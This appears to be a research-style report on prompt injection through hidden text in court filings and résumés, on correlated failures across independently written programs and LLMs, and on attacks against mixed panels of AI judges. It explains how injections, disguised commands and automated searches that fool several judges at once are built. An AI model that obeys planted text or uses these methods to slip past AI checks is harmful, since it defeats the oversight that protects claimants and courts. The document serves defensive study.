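Accounts differ on how the hidden text in the Parauapebas case was found. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, an AI tool that helps staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. Sagin writes that the judge noticed irregularities in the document and changed the font colour to reveal the text. Both may be right, since the judge could have checked the file after an alert from Galileu.

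The table contains only attempts that someone noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how often hidden text works. When an injection succeeds, the judge receives a slightly slanted summary and has no reason to search the file. The known authors were also careless. One put his instruction on all 20 pages, and another left gaps large enough to see on paper. Even so, the São Paulo paragraph went unnoticed from 2025 until May 2026.

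Sagin expects later audits to find such text easily, because a national database called Codex already held 3.6 billion court documents in 2023. But Codex stores them as plain text, without the colour of the type. An auditor could search it for sentences addressed to an AI, but would need the original files to find hidden arguments like those in the Supreme Court case.

### How often people hide text from human readers

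The best estimate of how common hidden instructions are comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés, dating back to 2019, from hireEZ, a company whose software matches applicants to jobs.

Their main detector first measures every piece of text in the PDF. It flags type smaller than 4 points, text that leaves almost no ink on the page, and text that nearly matches its background. To compare colours, it calculates

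d = √( (r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)² )

where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 255, in the text and in the background. The detector flags any distance below 15. Black text on white has a distance of 442, while a very pale grey with all three values at 250 has a distance of only 8.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judges whether the flagged text is an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. An adaptive attacker could try to write hidden text that also misleads GPT-5, so an office might prefer to have a person make this judgement.

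The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that 86.1% of the flags were correct. At that rate, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés contained hidden manipulation, or 0.9% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both this detector and a second one had cleared. But given a sample of only 100, the detectors could still have missed hidden text in up to 3% of the résumés they cleared, so the true figure could be as high as about 4%.

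Few of the flagged résumés resembled the court filings. In over 90%, the hidden text only added material such as extra skills or work experience, which could help an applicant in a keyword search. About 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of all those examined, contained explicit instructions to an AI. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common. In the collection that covers the whole period, the share of flagged résumés rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

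If benefit claimants behaved like these applicants, an office with 100,000 claims a year would receive about 900 with hidden text, including about 70 with explicit instructions. The real numbers could be quite different, because an applicant caught hiding keywords may only lose the job, while a claimant risks prosecution but might gain months of payments.

General-purpose injection detectors performed poorly on the same material. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden manipulation. Two found only 5 and 7 of the 100. The third found 87, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. A hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills, so these programs have little evidence of manipulation when they process only the text. However, the researchers' own detectors had already caught all 100 cases, so the test could not show whether the general-purpose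 programs would find manipulation that those detectors missed.

The second detector gives GPT-5 a picture of every page and the extracted text, and asks which text does not appear in the picture. Its precision was 92.7%. It costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, or $1,340 for 100,000, which is far more than the first detector but still cheap for a benefits office.

Using both detectors gives some protection against false accusations. Of 62,029 résumés, both flagged 517, and all 100 of these that the researchers checked were genuine. When only one detector flagged a résumé, it was right about half the time. The false alarms included watermarks, decorative text and visible passages that GPT-5 had wrongly reported as hidden. An office that acted only when both agreed would miss roughly 29% of the genuine cases that at least one had found, so it would do better to have a person review anything that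 only one flags. Both detectors rely on GPT-5, so the benefit of combining them comes from the different evidence they examine, not from using a second vendor.

Correctly detecting hidden text does not show who hid it or why. CIJMG suggests that a judge who suspects a hidden instruction should ask the party whether the petition contains one before imposing a fine for contempt.

### Human review and a second model

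Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 allows judges to use AI only as an aid. They must review its output critically and remain fully responsible for their decisions. This review should prevent a tool from granting a request merely because of an instruction hidden in white text. It offers less protection against a slanted summary, because the judge cannot see the hidden text either. A judge who compares the summary with the whole petition might notice what is missing, but the tool is meant to make that reading unnecessary. CNJ warns that review can become a formality in busy courts. It recommends that tools link their statements to passages in the file, and that a tool meant only to summarise trigger an alert if it produces something that looks like a ruling.

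CIJMG proposes that judges tell their AI tool to ignore and report any instruction it finds in a case file. This safeguard is free to add, but a successful injection would override it. CIJMG also asks the Minas Gerais courts to consider using a second AI model to check the first one's work for signs of manipulation.

A second model from another vendor might not follow an instruction that the first followed. But if it reads the same extracted text, it also receives the hidden sentence, which applies to both models if it is addressed to any AI. A model given only an image of the page never receives the white text, and could detect that the first model's summary does not match the visible petition. An office could get this protection by giving the extracted text to one copy of a model and the page image to another, but not by giving the extracted text to models from three vendors.

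## Independently written programs that fail together, from 1986 to language models

An office that sends each claim to models from three vendors is relying on an idea from the 1970s. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on the same input, and the system takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

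Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two early uses of multi-version programming, each with two versions. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. A benefits office that requires two approvals and sends disputed claims to a caseworker follows the same design, which gives no protection when both components make the same mistake.

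### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

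The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255, ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

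Shared teaching cannot explain the result, because the joint failures involved versions from both universities. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

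Voting still helped a great deal. A single version failed on an average of 702 tests per million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three versions would have failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failures more than thirtyfold.

### The critics and the reply

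Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, attacked the experiment together with several former students, blaming the result on a casual programming process, inexperienced student programmers and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program still failed together with one written by a student who had none.

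The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six versions, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the important question for a voting system is whether versions fail on the same input, because the system compares outputs. The UCLA study had not tested this. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

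Another objection was that the six-page specification left little room for diversity, compared with the 64-page one in the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the versions more alike. Their answer seems right, and it also applies to an office that gives three models the same detailed instructions for assessing a claim.

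One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote goes wrong only if the failing versions give the same wrong answer, since otherwise the system can detect that there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. An office could send a case with no majority to a caseworker, but Joseph's distinction does not help when the only verdicts are to pay or to refuse, because each claim then has only one possible wrong verdict and all the models that are wrong give it.

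The best reply to the critics came from another experiment, in which four universities wrote 20 versions of a different program for NASA, using a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed them included one of the critics, John Kelly, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They objected to calculating a system's reliability as if its versions failed independently, but they did not claim that N-version programming is useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

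### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect joint failures. In their model, some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, taken over all the versions that teams might write. Two teams that work separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives the probability of joint failure, E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

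E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

As in the joint failure formula, the first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, it is positive, and programs written by two teams that never communicate will fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose θ is 0.9 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. One version then fails on 0.999% of inputs, and independence predicts that two fail together on about 0.01%. The true figure is

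0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0081

or 0.81%, about 81 times the prediction. If three versions must all fail before the system does, the figure falls only to 0.73%. A majority vote among three fails on 0.97% of inputs, hardly better than a single version, because on the hard inputs the wrong answer usually wins the vote. With five versions the vote does slightly worse, at 0.99%.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this model to AI systems that write, check and attack software. AI developers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and use the same tests, so largely the same inputs may be hard for all their models. Ghanem therefore considers a different vendor's name weak evidence of independence. In one analysis he cites, nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly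 the same mistakes.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs. The probability of joint failure becomes

E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

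Suppose each method again fails with probability 0.9 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest, but the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap. Joint failure falls from 0.81% to about 0.002%, a fifth of the rate expected if failures were independent, even though each version is as reliable as before. For hidden white text, an office can approximate this by giving one model the extracted text and another only the page image.

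### An attacker chooses the hardest input

All these figures are averages over ordinary inputs. A fraudster sends only the inputs most likely to work, so his chance of defeating both versions is the largest value of θ(x)² rather than its average. In the first example, that is 0.9² = 81%, although both versions fail together on only 0.81% of ordinary inputs. A majority vote among three versions fails on such an input 97% of the time, compared with 90% for one version, so the vote makes his attack more likely to succeed.

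If every input were equally hard, an attacker would have no harder inputs to look for, and two versions would fail together about 0.01% of the time whatever he sent. The attacker therefore exploits the same variation in difficulty that causes accidental joint failures.

The 81% is the attacker's chance of success before he has tried the input on this particular pair. Once the input has worked, it is more likely to work again against conventional programs, which normally give the same answer every time, than against language models.

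Different methods help much more here. In the second example, the worst input defeats both versions with a probability of 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09%. But that holds only if no input is hard for both methods. Tests on ordinary claims cannot rule out such an input, because a fraudster can write a file unlike any honest claim. The attacker in Littlewood and Strigini's 2004 work looks for this kind of shared weakness.

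### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to language models that write and test programs. They collected one attempt from each of 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million more. The table compares the two experiments. The figures for three versions in 1986, and for three independent versions in both years, follow from the published counts.

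| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three versions voting | 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting cut the average number of failures by a factor of 19 for the students' programs in 1986, but only by a factor of 3 for the agents' programs in 2026. The agents might still look more independent if we only count joint failures, which were 3.7 times as common as independence predicts for the agents and ten times as common for the students. That count doesn't reflect how much voting helps, because a test on which two versions fail counts the same as one on which sixteen do.

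The agents' programs typically failed together in large groups. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs all failed on the same set of inputs. In 87 of the 121 pairs, the two programs came from different coding tools.

The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in Python, Rust and Pascal. All the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex passed every test, so adding programs from other vendors could not have improved on them.

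Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, because 68% of the possible three-version systems never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. That is a fair reading for random inputs, but an attacker who knew about the circle mistake would send triangles that trigger it every time. A vote would stop the attack only if most of the versions handled those triangles correctly.

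### Voting gains on 224 programming problems

One specification may be unusual, so a broader test is useful. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and let the rest vote. To separate the value of diversity from the quality of the programs, they calculated

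effectiveness = actual gain from voting ÷ gain expected if failures were independent

On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have delivered if the programs had failed independently.

The choice of models made the largest difference. Effectiveness was 0.27 when all three programs came from the same model and 0.44 when they came from at least two. Changing the style of the prompt raised effectiveness only from 0.41 to 0.44. An office that runs one model three times with differently worded instructions can therefore expect little benefit from the vote.

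No combination of models beat the best single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS solved 98% of its problems alone, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most from voting, relative to the gain expected if programs failed independently, with an effectiveness of 0.69 for five programs, but this did not make up for Gemini being the weaker model.

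Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, and an attacker can choose such inputs deliberately. When Nogueira and colleagues read some of the faulty programs, they found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. A tester who compared only the patterns could overestimate how diverse these programs were.

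The study did not include the largest models of 2026. Newer models would presumably solve more of the problems, but their remaining failures would not necessarily overlap less.

The six leading models that Sánchez tested on financial documents were much newer, but their errors were still correlated, at 0.43 on average or 0.21 after the provisional re-marking. When the models had to search the full folder, they correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions that needed two linked look-ups, but 38% to 71% of those that needed five. Putting the average failure rate for each number of look-ups into Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a correlation of only about 0.1, so the rest must come from other shared difficulties or from the marking.

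### A different model or a different vendor

In most of these studies, a change of vendor also means a change of model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tried to separate the two effects. Their main experiment used retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, in which one agent passed its work to a second. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller Mistral model or a Google model, and each pairing was tested on 6,000 tasks. A conventional program scored the results.

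| Second agent's model | First fails (%) | Second fails (%) | Both fail (%) | Both, if independent (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 14.6 | 784 |
| Ministral 8B | 39.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 19.9 | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 37.9 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 14.0 | 107 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly two agents' failures are associated. It is the number of tasks on which both fail times the number on which neither fails, divided by the number on which only the first fails times the number on which only the second fails. The ratio is 1 when the failures are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer it to the ordinary correlation, which unequal failure rates can distort. The ordinary correlation made the pair from different vendors look more alike than the two different Mistral models (0.82 against 0.75), apparently because Ministral 8B failed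 so much more often.

Changing the model cut the odds ratio from 784 to 131. Changing the vendor as well lowered it to 107, a further drop that could be due to chance. Even the larger drop had a modest practical effect. A second copy of the same model succeeded on 8% of the tasks that the first agent had failed, and Google's model succeeded on 13%. Part of the overlap in failures arose because the second agent received the first one's faulty work. Changing the model also reduced the association in two smaller experiments where the agents worked separately.

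The vendor comparison used only one model from each company, with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, so its thousands of tasks give a precise result for those two models but little evidence about vendors in general. All three experiments pointed towards a small benefit from changing vendor, and in one of them the odds ratio fell by a factor of about 1.6 (95% interval 1.05 to 2.6). Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that the vendor had no consistent effect once the models differed.

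*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models but did not control how they were paired. It used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 open models to about 12,000 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

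After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. Using a different vendor therefore seems to help somewhat, but most of the agreement remains. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

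Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and found that the wrong answers matched more often when the models were more accurate, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests, and found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The difference in measures may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Nogueira and colleagues' measure is closer to what an office needs, because two models that wrongly approve a claim necessarily give the same wrong answer.

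Correlated judgements also affect honest people. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each of which ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that gap is legitimate, because some applicants were less suitable. The rest comes from shared errors, which would also harm honest claimants at a benefits office where any one model can approve a claim. A claimant wrongly refused by one model would be less likely to be approved by the others than if the models made errors independently.

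## Panels of AI judges from different model families

Most of the studies of shared errors did not involve deliberate attacks, so they offer only indirect evidence on fraud. The strongest published case for mixed panels comes from *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025), which tested attacks on *AI judges*, language models that score or compare texts. Maloyan and Namiot found panels of judges from different model families much harder to manipulate than single judges. A model that reads a benefit claim and recommends paying or refusing it does similar work to these judges.

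Research on the security of AI judges is still young. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works selected from 863.

### Results for five and seven judges

Maloyan and Namiot tested three open models (two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a small Llama 3.2 from Meta) and two closed ones (GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). All five are now well behind the best models on sale. The judges did four kinds of tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers or reviewing code. Maloyan and Namiot tried each attack on each judge 200 times, using 50 items per task. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its choice between two answers.

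The simplest attack was a command to give a high score. The second put a string of long, rare words before the command, and the third surrounded the command with text that looked like part of the evaluation. The fourth was an automatic search that started with 50 candidate texts, kept those that influenced the judge most, and recombined and rewrote them for up to 20 rounds. The table gives success rates in percent, with the last row calculated from the five single rates.

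| | Plain command | Rare words first | Disguised command | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Mixed panel of five | 18.7 | 15.3 | 22.5 | 26.8 |
| Mixed panel of seven | 12.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 19.3 |
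| Majority of the five single judges, if they failed independently | 49 | 33 | 55 | 66 |

The panels took the majority verdict or the median score, and reached a decision only if at least 60% of the judges agreed. An attacker therefore needs three votes in a panel of five but five votes in a panel of seven, because four out of seven is only 57%. Some of the improvement from five judges to seven may come from this stricter threshold, which an office could adopt without buying more models.

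Adding judges does not always help. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes tests of attack-detection panels and concludes that choosing the models carefully mattered more than how many there were.

The automatic search succeeded on average 53% of the time when the hostile text was in the material being judged, and 69% when the attacker could alter the judge's own instructions. A fraudulent claimant can only add text to the material being judged, and the panel results do not separate the two kinds of attack.

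### Comparison with the best single judge

Maloyan returned to these results in a dissertation, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026). Its main finding is that panels of five to seven judges cut the success rate of the automatic search by 47 to 55 percentage points, starting from the 73.8% for Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable judge in the study.

That comparison overstates the panel's benefit. Replacing Gemma 3 4B with another single model, Claude 3 Opus, would cut the rate by 31 points, more than half of the largest reported fall. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the panel of five lowers the rate by 16 points and the panel of seven by 24. The dissertation also reports a rate of 39.4% for a panel of three, which is within the margin of error of Claude's 42.9%.

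The remaining gain is large. On all four attacks, the panel of seven let through less than half as many adversarial inputs as the best single judge. The panel needed about seven times as much computing as one judge, but it takes little extra time if the office queries all the judges at once.

Maloyan is more cautious about the source of the gain in his dissertation than he and Namiot were in their 2025 paper, which reported that mixed panels did significantly better than panels with a single architecture. In the dissertation, he calls the evidence on same-family panels preliminary and says that measuring the effect needs a separate study. He also says that the minimum diversity needed for a stable benefit is an open problem. An agency therefore cannot use these results to decide whether two vendors' models are different enough.

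### Why the gain is hard to explain

The usual mathematical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows when each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time. Maloyan estimates each judge's accuracy as the share of automatic-search attacks it resists, which is 57% for Claude 3 Opus, 54% for GPT-4, 42% for Llama and 26% for Gemma 3 4B. He accepts that the theorem cannot explain the panels' success given these accuracies.

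His own explanation is that a text tailored to one judge works only partly on the others, so they can outvote the judge that it fools. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the study's transfer rates allow a rough test of it. Between open models, attacks transferred 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the method. From open to closed models the range was 22% to 35%. (Two of the three open judges were Gemma models, so the higher range partly reflects transfer within a family.)

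Suppose an attacker tunes a text on Gemma 3 4B, where the automatic search works 73.8% of the time. For this method, the transfer rate is 58% to another open judge and 35% to a closed one. If the other four judges in the table fail independently at those rates, at least two of them join Gemma 64% of the time, and the attacker wins the vote in at least

0.738 × 0.64 = 47%

of attempts. The reported figure for a panel of five is 26.8%. Partial transfer therefore explains only some of the gain. It explains even less for the plain command, which is not tailored to any judge. Five independent judges with the rates in the table would lose the vote to it 49% of the time, compared with the 18.7% that Maloyan and Namiot reported.

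The panels may have had other members. An appendix to the 2025 paper lists two more small open models but gives no success rates for them, and Maloyan and Namiot do not state which models were on each panel. Taking the median score, or requiring 60% agreement, may also have stopped some attacks that fooled several judges.

A smaller oddity is that most of the single-judge rates are not multiples of 0.5%, as shares of 200 attempts have to be, so the researchers must have left out some attempts or averaged them in another way. Another is that attacks that had worked on closed models transferred to open models less often than attacks from other open models did, the reverse of what the Gray Swan replay found. None of this shows that the panels failed to help, but a study that publishes each judge's vote is needed to confirm the size of the gain.

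### Attacks tuned on one judge at a time

The automatic search adapts to the replies of only one judge. According to the dissertation, it sends up to 1,000 queries to a single target model and returns the text that worked best on that model. The panel results therefore show how well a group of judges resists texts tuned on one model.

The automatic search's tuning was partly specific to the judge it queried. On average, the search succeeded 68% of the time against open judges it could query directly, and 58% of the time when it had tuned its texts on another open judge. The fixed attacks' success rate barely fell from one judge to another, because they were not tuned to any judge.

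An attacker who knew the panel could score each candidate text by how many of the judges it fooled. With seven judges, the same search would take 7,000 queries instead of 1,000, which is worthwhile for someone who expects to reuse the text on many claims. Neither publication reports testing this attack.

A contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, has shown that people can write a text aimed at a whole panel of AI judges. Participants wrote short essays to make several judges disagree as much as possible, and Maloyan and Namiot took one of their attacks from the winning entry. A fraudster would want the judges to agree, because an essay that split them would bring the claim to a caseworker's attention if the office refers disputed cases to one.

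### Searching on several models at once

Attacks on several models together have a longer history with pictures. The attacker looks for a small change to a picture that raises the average error of n surrogate models:

maximise (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

where J₁ is the first model's error on the altered picture, J₂ the second's, and so on. A change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate raises only one of these terms. A change to a feature that all the surrogates rely on raises every term, so the search favours it, and such changes tend to transfer. Zou and colleagues' suffix search of 2023 used the same principle on text.

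*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the number of surrogate models affects attack success on eight target models. With one common attack method, the average success rate was 72.6% with four surrogates and 93.2% with twenty, which took about five times as much computing. Drawing a different four from the twenty at each step raised the rate to 88.4% with no more computing than four fixed surrogates.

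All twenty surrogates were convolutional networks, which analyse a picture through small overlapping patches. Two of the targets were vision transformers, which have a different design. The attack's success rate on these two rose from 55% and 52% with four surrogates to 86% and 87% with twenty. Their different design gave some protection against an attacker with few surrogates, but much less against one with many.

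A fraudster who knows which models are on a panel can include them among the models he searches on, if he can rent them. If every judge must approve, he does better to focus on whichever judge is currently hardest to fool than to raise the average score, which can rise while one judge still rejects the input. If only a majority must approve, he can ignore the most resistant judges.

### Earlier panels of image classifiers

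*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences for image classifiers, assuming that the attacker had full access to every component.

One defence, built much like a panel of judges, combined a general classifier for handwritten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. Its designers expected that no attack could fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. Warren He and colleagues searched for changes to the images that would fool all of these together, and succeeded on every image they tried. The classifiers all agreed on the wrong digit that the attacker had chosen. The changes had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but were still small.

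Another defence combined three separately designed detectors of altered images and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it, which is equivalent to requiring every judge's approval. Attacks made on one of the detectors fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, so a test that only replayed those attacks would have shown the combination stopping at least 82% of them. But when He and colleagues searched for pictures that passed all three detectors at once, they found them with changes only about 60% larger than those needed with no detector.

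The tests of AI judges have the same gap, because low transfer from one judge does not show how hard it is to find a text that fools the whole panel. A fraudster cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, so his search is less efficient than the search against image classifiers. But he does not have to keep his changes invisible, and can rewrite a whole letter as long as it still looks like a letter.

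The third defence compared a classifier's answer on a picture with its answers on simplified versions of that picture. On handwritten digits, attackers had to make changes 23% larger to beat two kinds of simplification combined than to beat the stronger kind alone, but on small colour photographs the combination was easier to beat than the stronger kind alone.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

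Later researchers tried to create diversity deliberately. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) proposed training the models in a group to rank the wrong answers differently, so that an attack would push them towards different mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, a separate team, reported in *DVERGE* (2020) that groups trained this way remained highly vulnerable, because models with different outputs could still share weaknesses.

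DVERGE directly targets the weaknesses of each model in a group. For each member, it creates pictures that look like one thing to a person but trigger that member's features for something else, then trains the other members to label those pictures by what they really show. Each member gradually learns to rely on features that do not mislead the rest. On a collection of small photographs, this almost eliminated transfer within the group, and adding members made the group more resistant.

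DVERGE was designed to defend an ensemble against attacks prepared on outside models, but each model in the ensemble can still be easy to fool. To defend against an attacker with full access, the DVERGE paper combines the method with *adversarial training*, in which a model is trained on attacks against itself.

*TRS* (2021) provides a theory of when differences between models prevent transfer. A model's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the input raises its error fastest. If S is the smallest similarity between two models' gradients on any input, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, then under the theorem's conditions the transfer rate is at least roughly

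C − k · √(1 − S)

where C and k are positive constants for the two models and the attack. The more alike the gradients are, the more transfer the formula guarantees.

However, gradients at right angles do not guarantee low transfer. Two models' boundaries between "pay" and "refuse" can run almost side by side while zigzagging in different directions, so that a slightly larger step crosses both. A guarantee also requires the models to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change only slowly from one input to the next. A linear model is perfectly smooth because its gradient is the same everywhere, which is why Hsu and colleagues' theorem depended only on the angle.

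The TRS method trains a group of models for both properties. Its developers tested it on three image datasets against eight attacks that had full access to the models, and it beat six earlier group-training methods. This is evidence that diversity can help even against an attacker who knows the whole panel, at least when the panel is built for that purpose.

DVERGE and TRS train all the models in an ensemble together, so that each adjusts to the weaknesses of the others. A benefits office cannot build its panel this way, because commercial vendors train their models separately. The office can only test finished products and choose among them, and a vendor's next update may undo any difference the office found.

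### Attacks made for the panel

Defences for language models have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. None of these defences was a panel of models from different vendors, so the result does not show that such a panel would fail as badly.

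A mixed panel still stops many attacks that were not designed to beat it, such as a command that a claimant copies from the internet or a sentence he tunes on the one chatbot he uses. Maloyan and Namiot's results support this even when the panel is compared with the best single judge, although the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Many fraudsters may never get beyond such attacks, so the benefit could be worth paying for.

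There is little data on how well a mixed panel resists a text designed to fool all its members. A tester could run the same search against the panel and against its best member, with the same number of queries for each, and compare the success rates under each approval rule. The tester should also resubmit the successful texts with new claims.

Keeping the panel's membership secret is unlikely to make up for the missing evidence. Maloyan argues that hiding a model's architecture is not a sound defence when attacks transfer as readily as they did between the open judges he tested. A public agency would also struggle to keep the membership secret, because government contracts often name the vendor.

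## Seven stacked safeguards and how much their failures overlap

The test missing for mixed panels, an attack on the whole combination and on its best member, does exist for several safeguards around a single model. Security guides recommend such stacks because safeguards that work differently ought to make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that nobody had measured whether this is true of any pair, so they built a stack of seven and measured it:

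- A *likelihood filter* blocks prompts containing a passage that the protected model finds very improbable, such as a computed suffix.
- An *oddity check* looks for unusual tokens with a simple statistic and uses no model.
- A *guard model* with 8 billion parameters classifies the prompt and the reply as safe or unsafe.
- An *early probe* and a *middle probe* are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal representations, at an early and a middle layer.
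- A *priming prompt* is a standing instruction that makes the model more inclined to refuse.
- A *scrambler* gives the model four copies of the prompt, each with 10% of its characters swapped, and returns an answer or a refusal according to what most copies produced.

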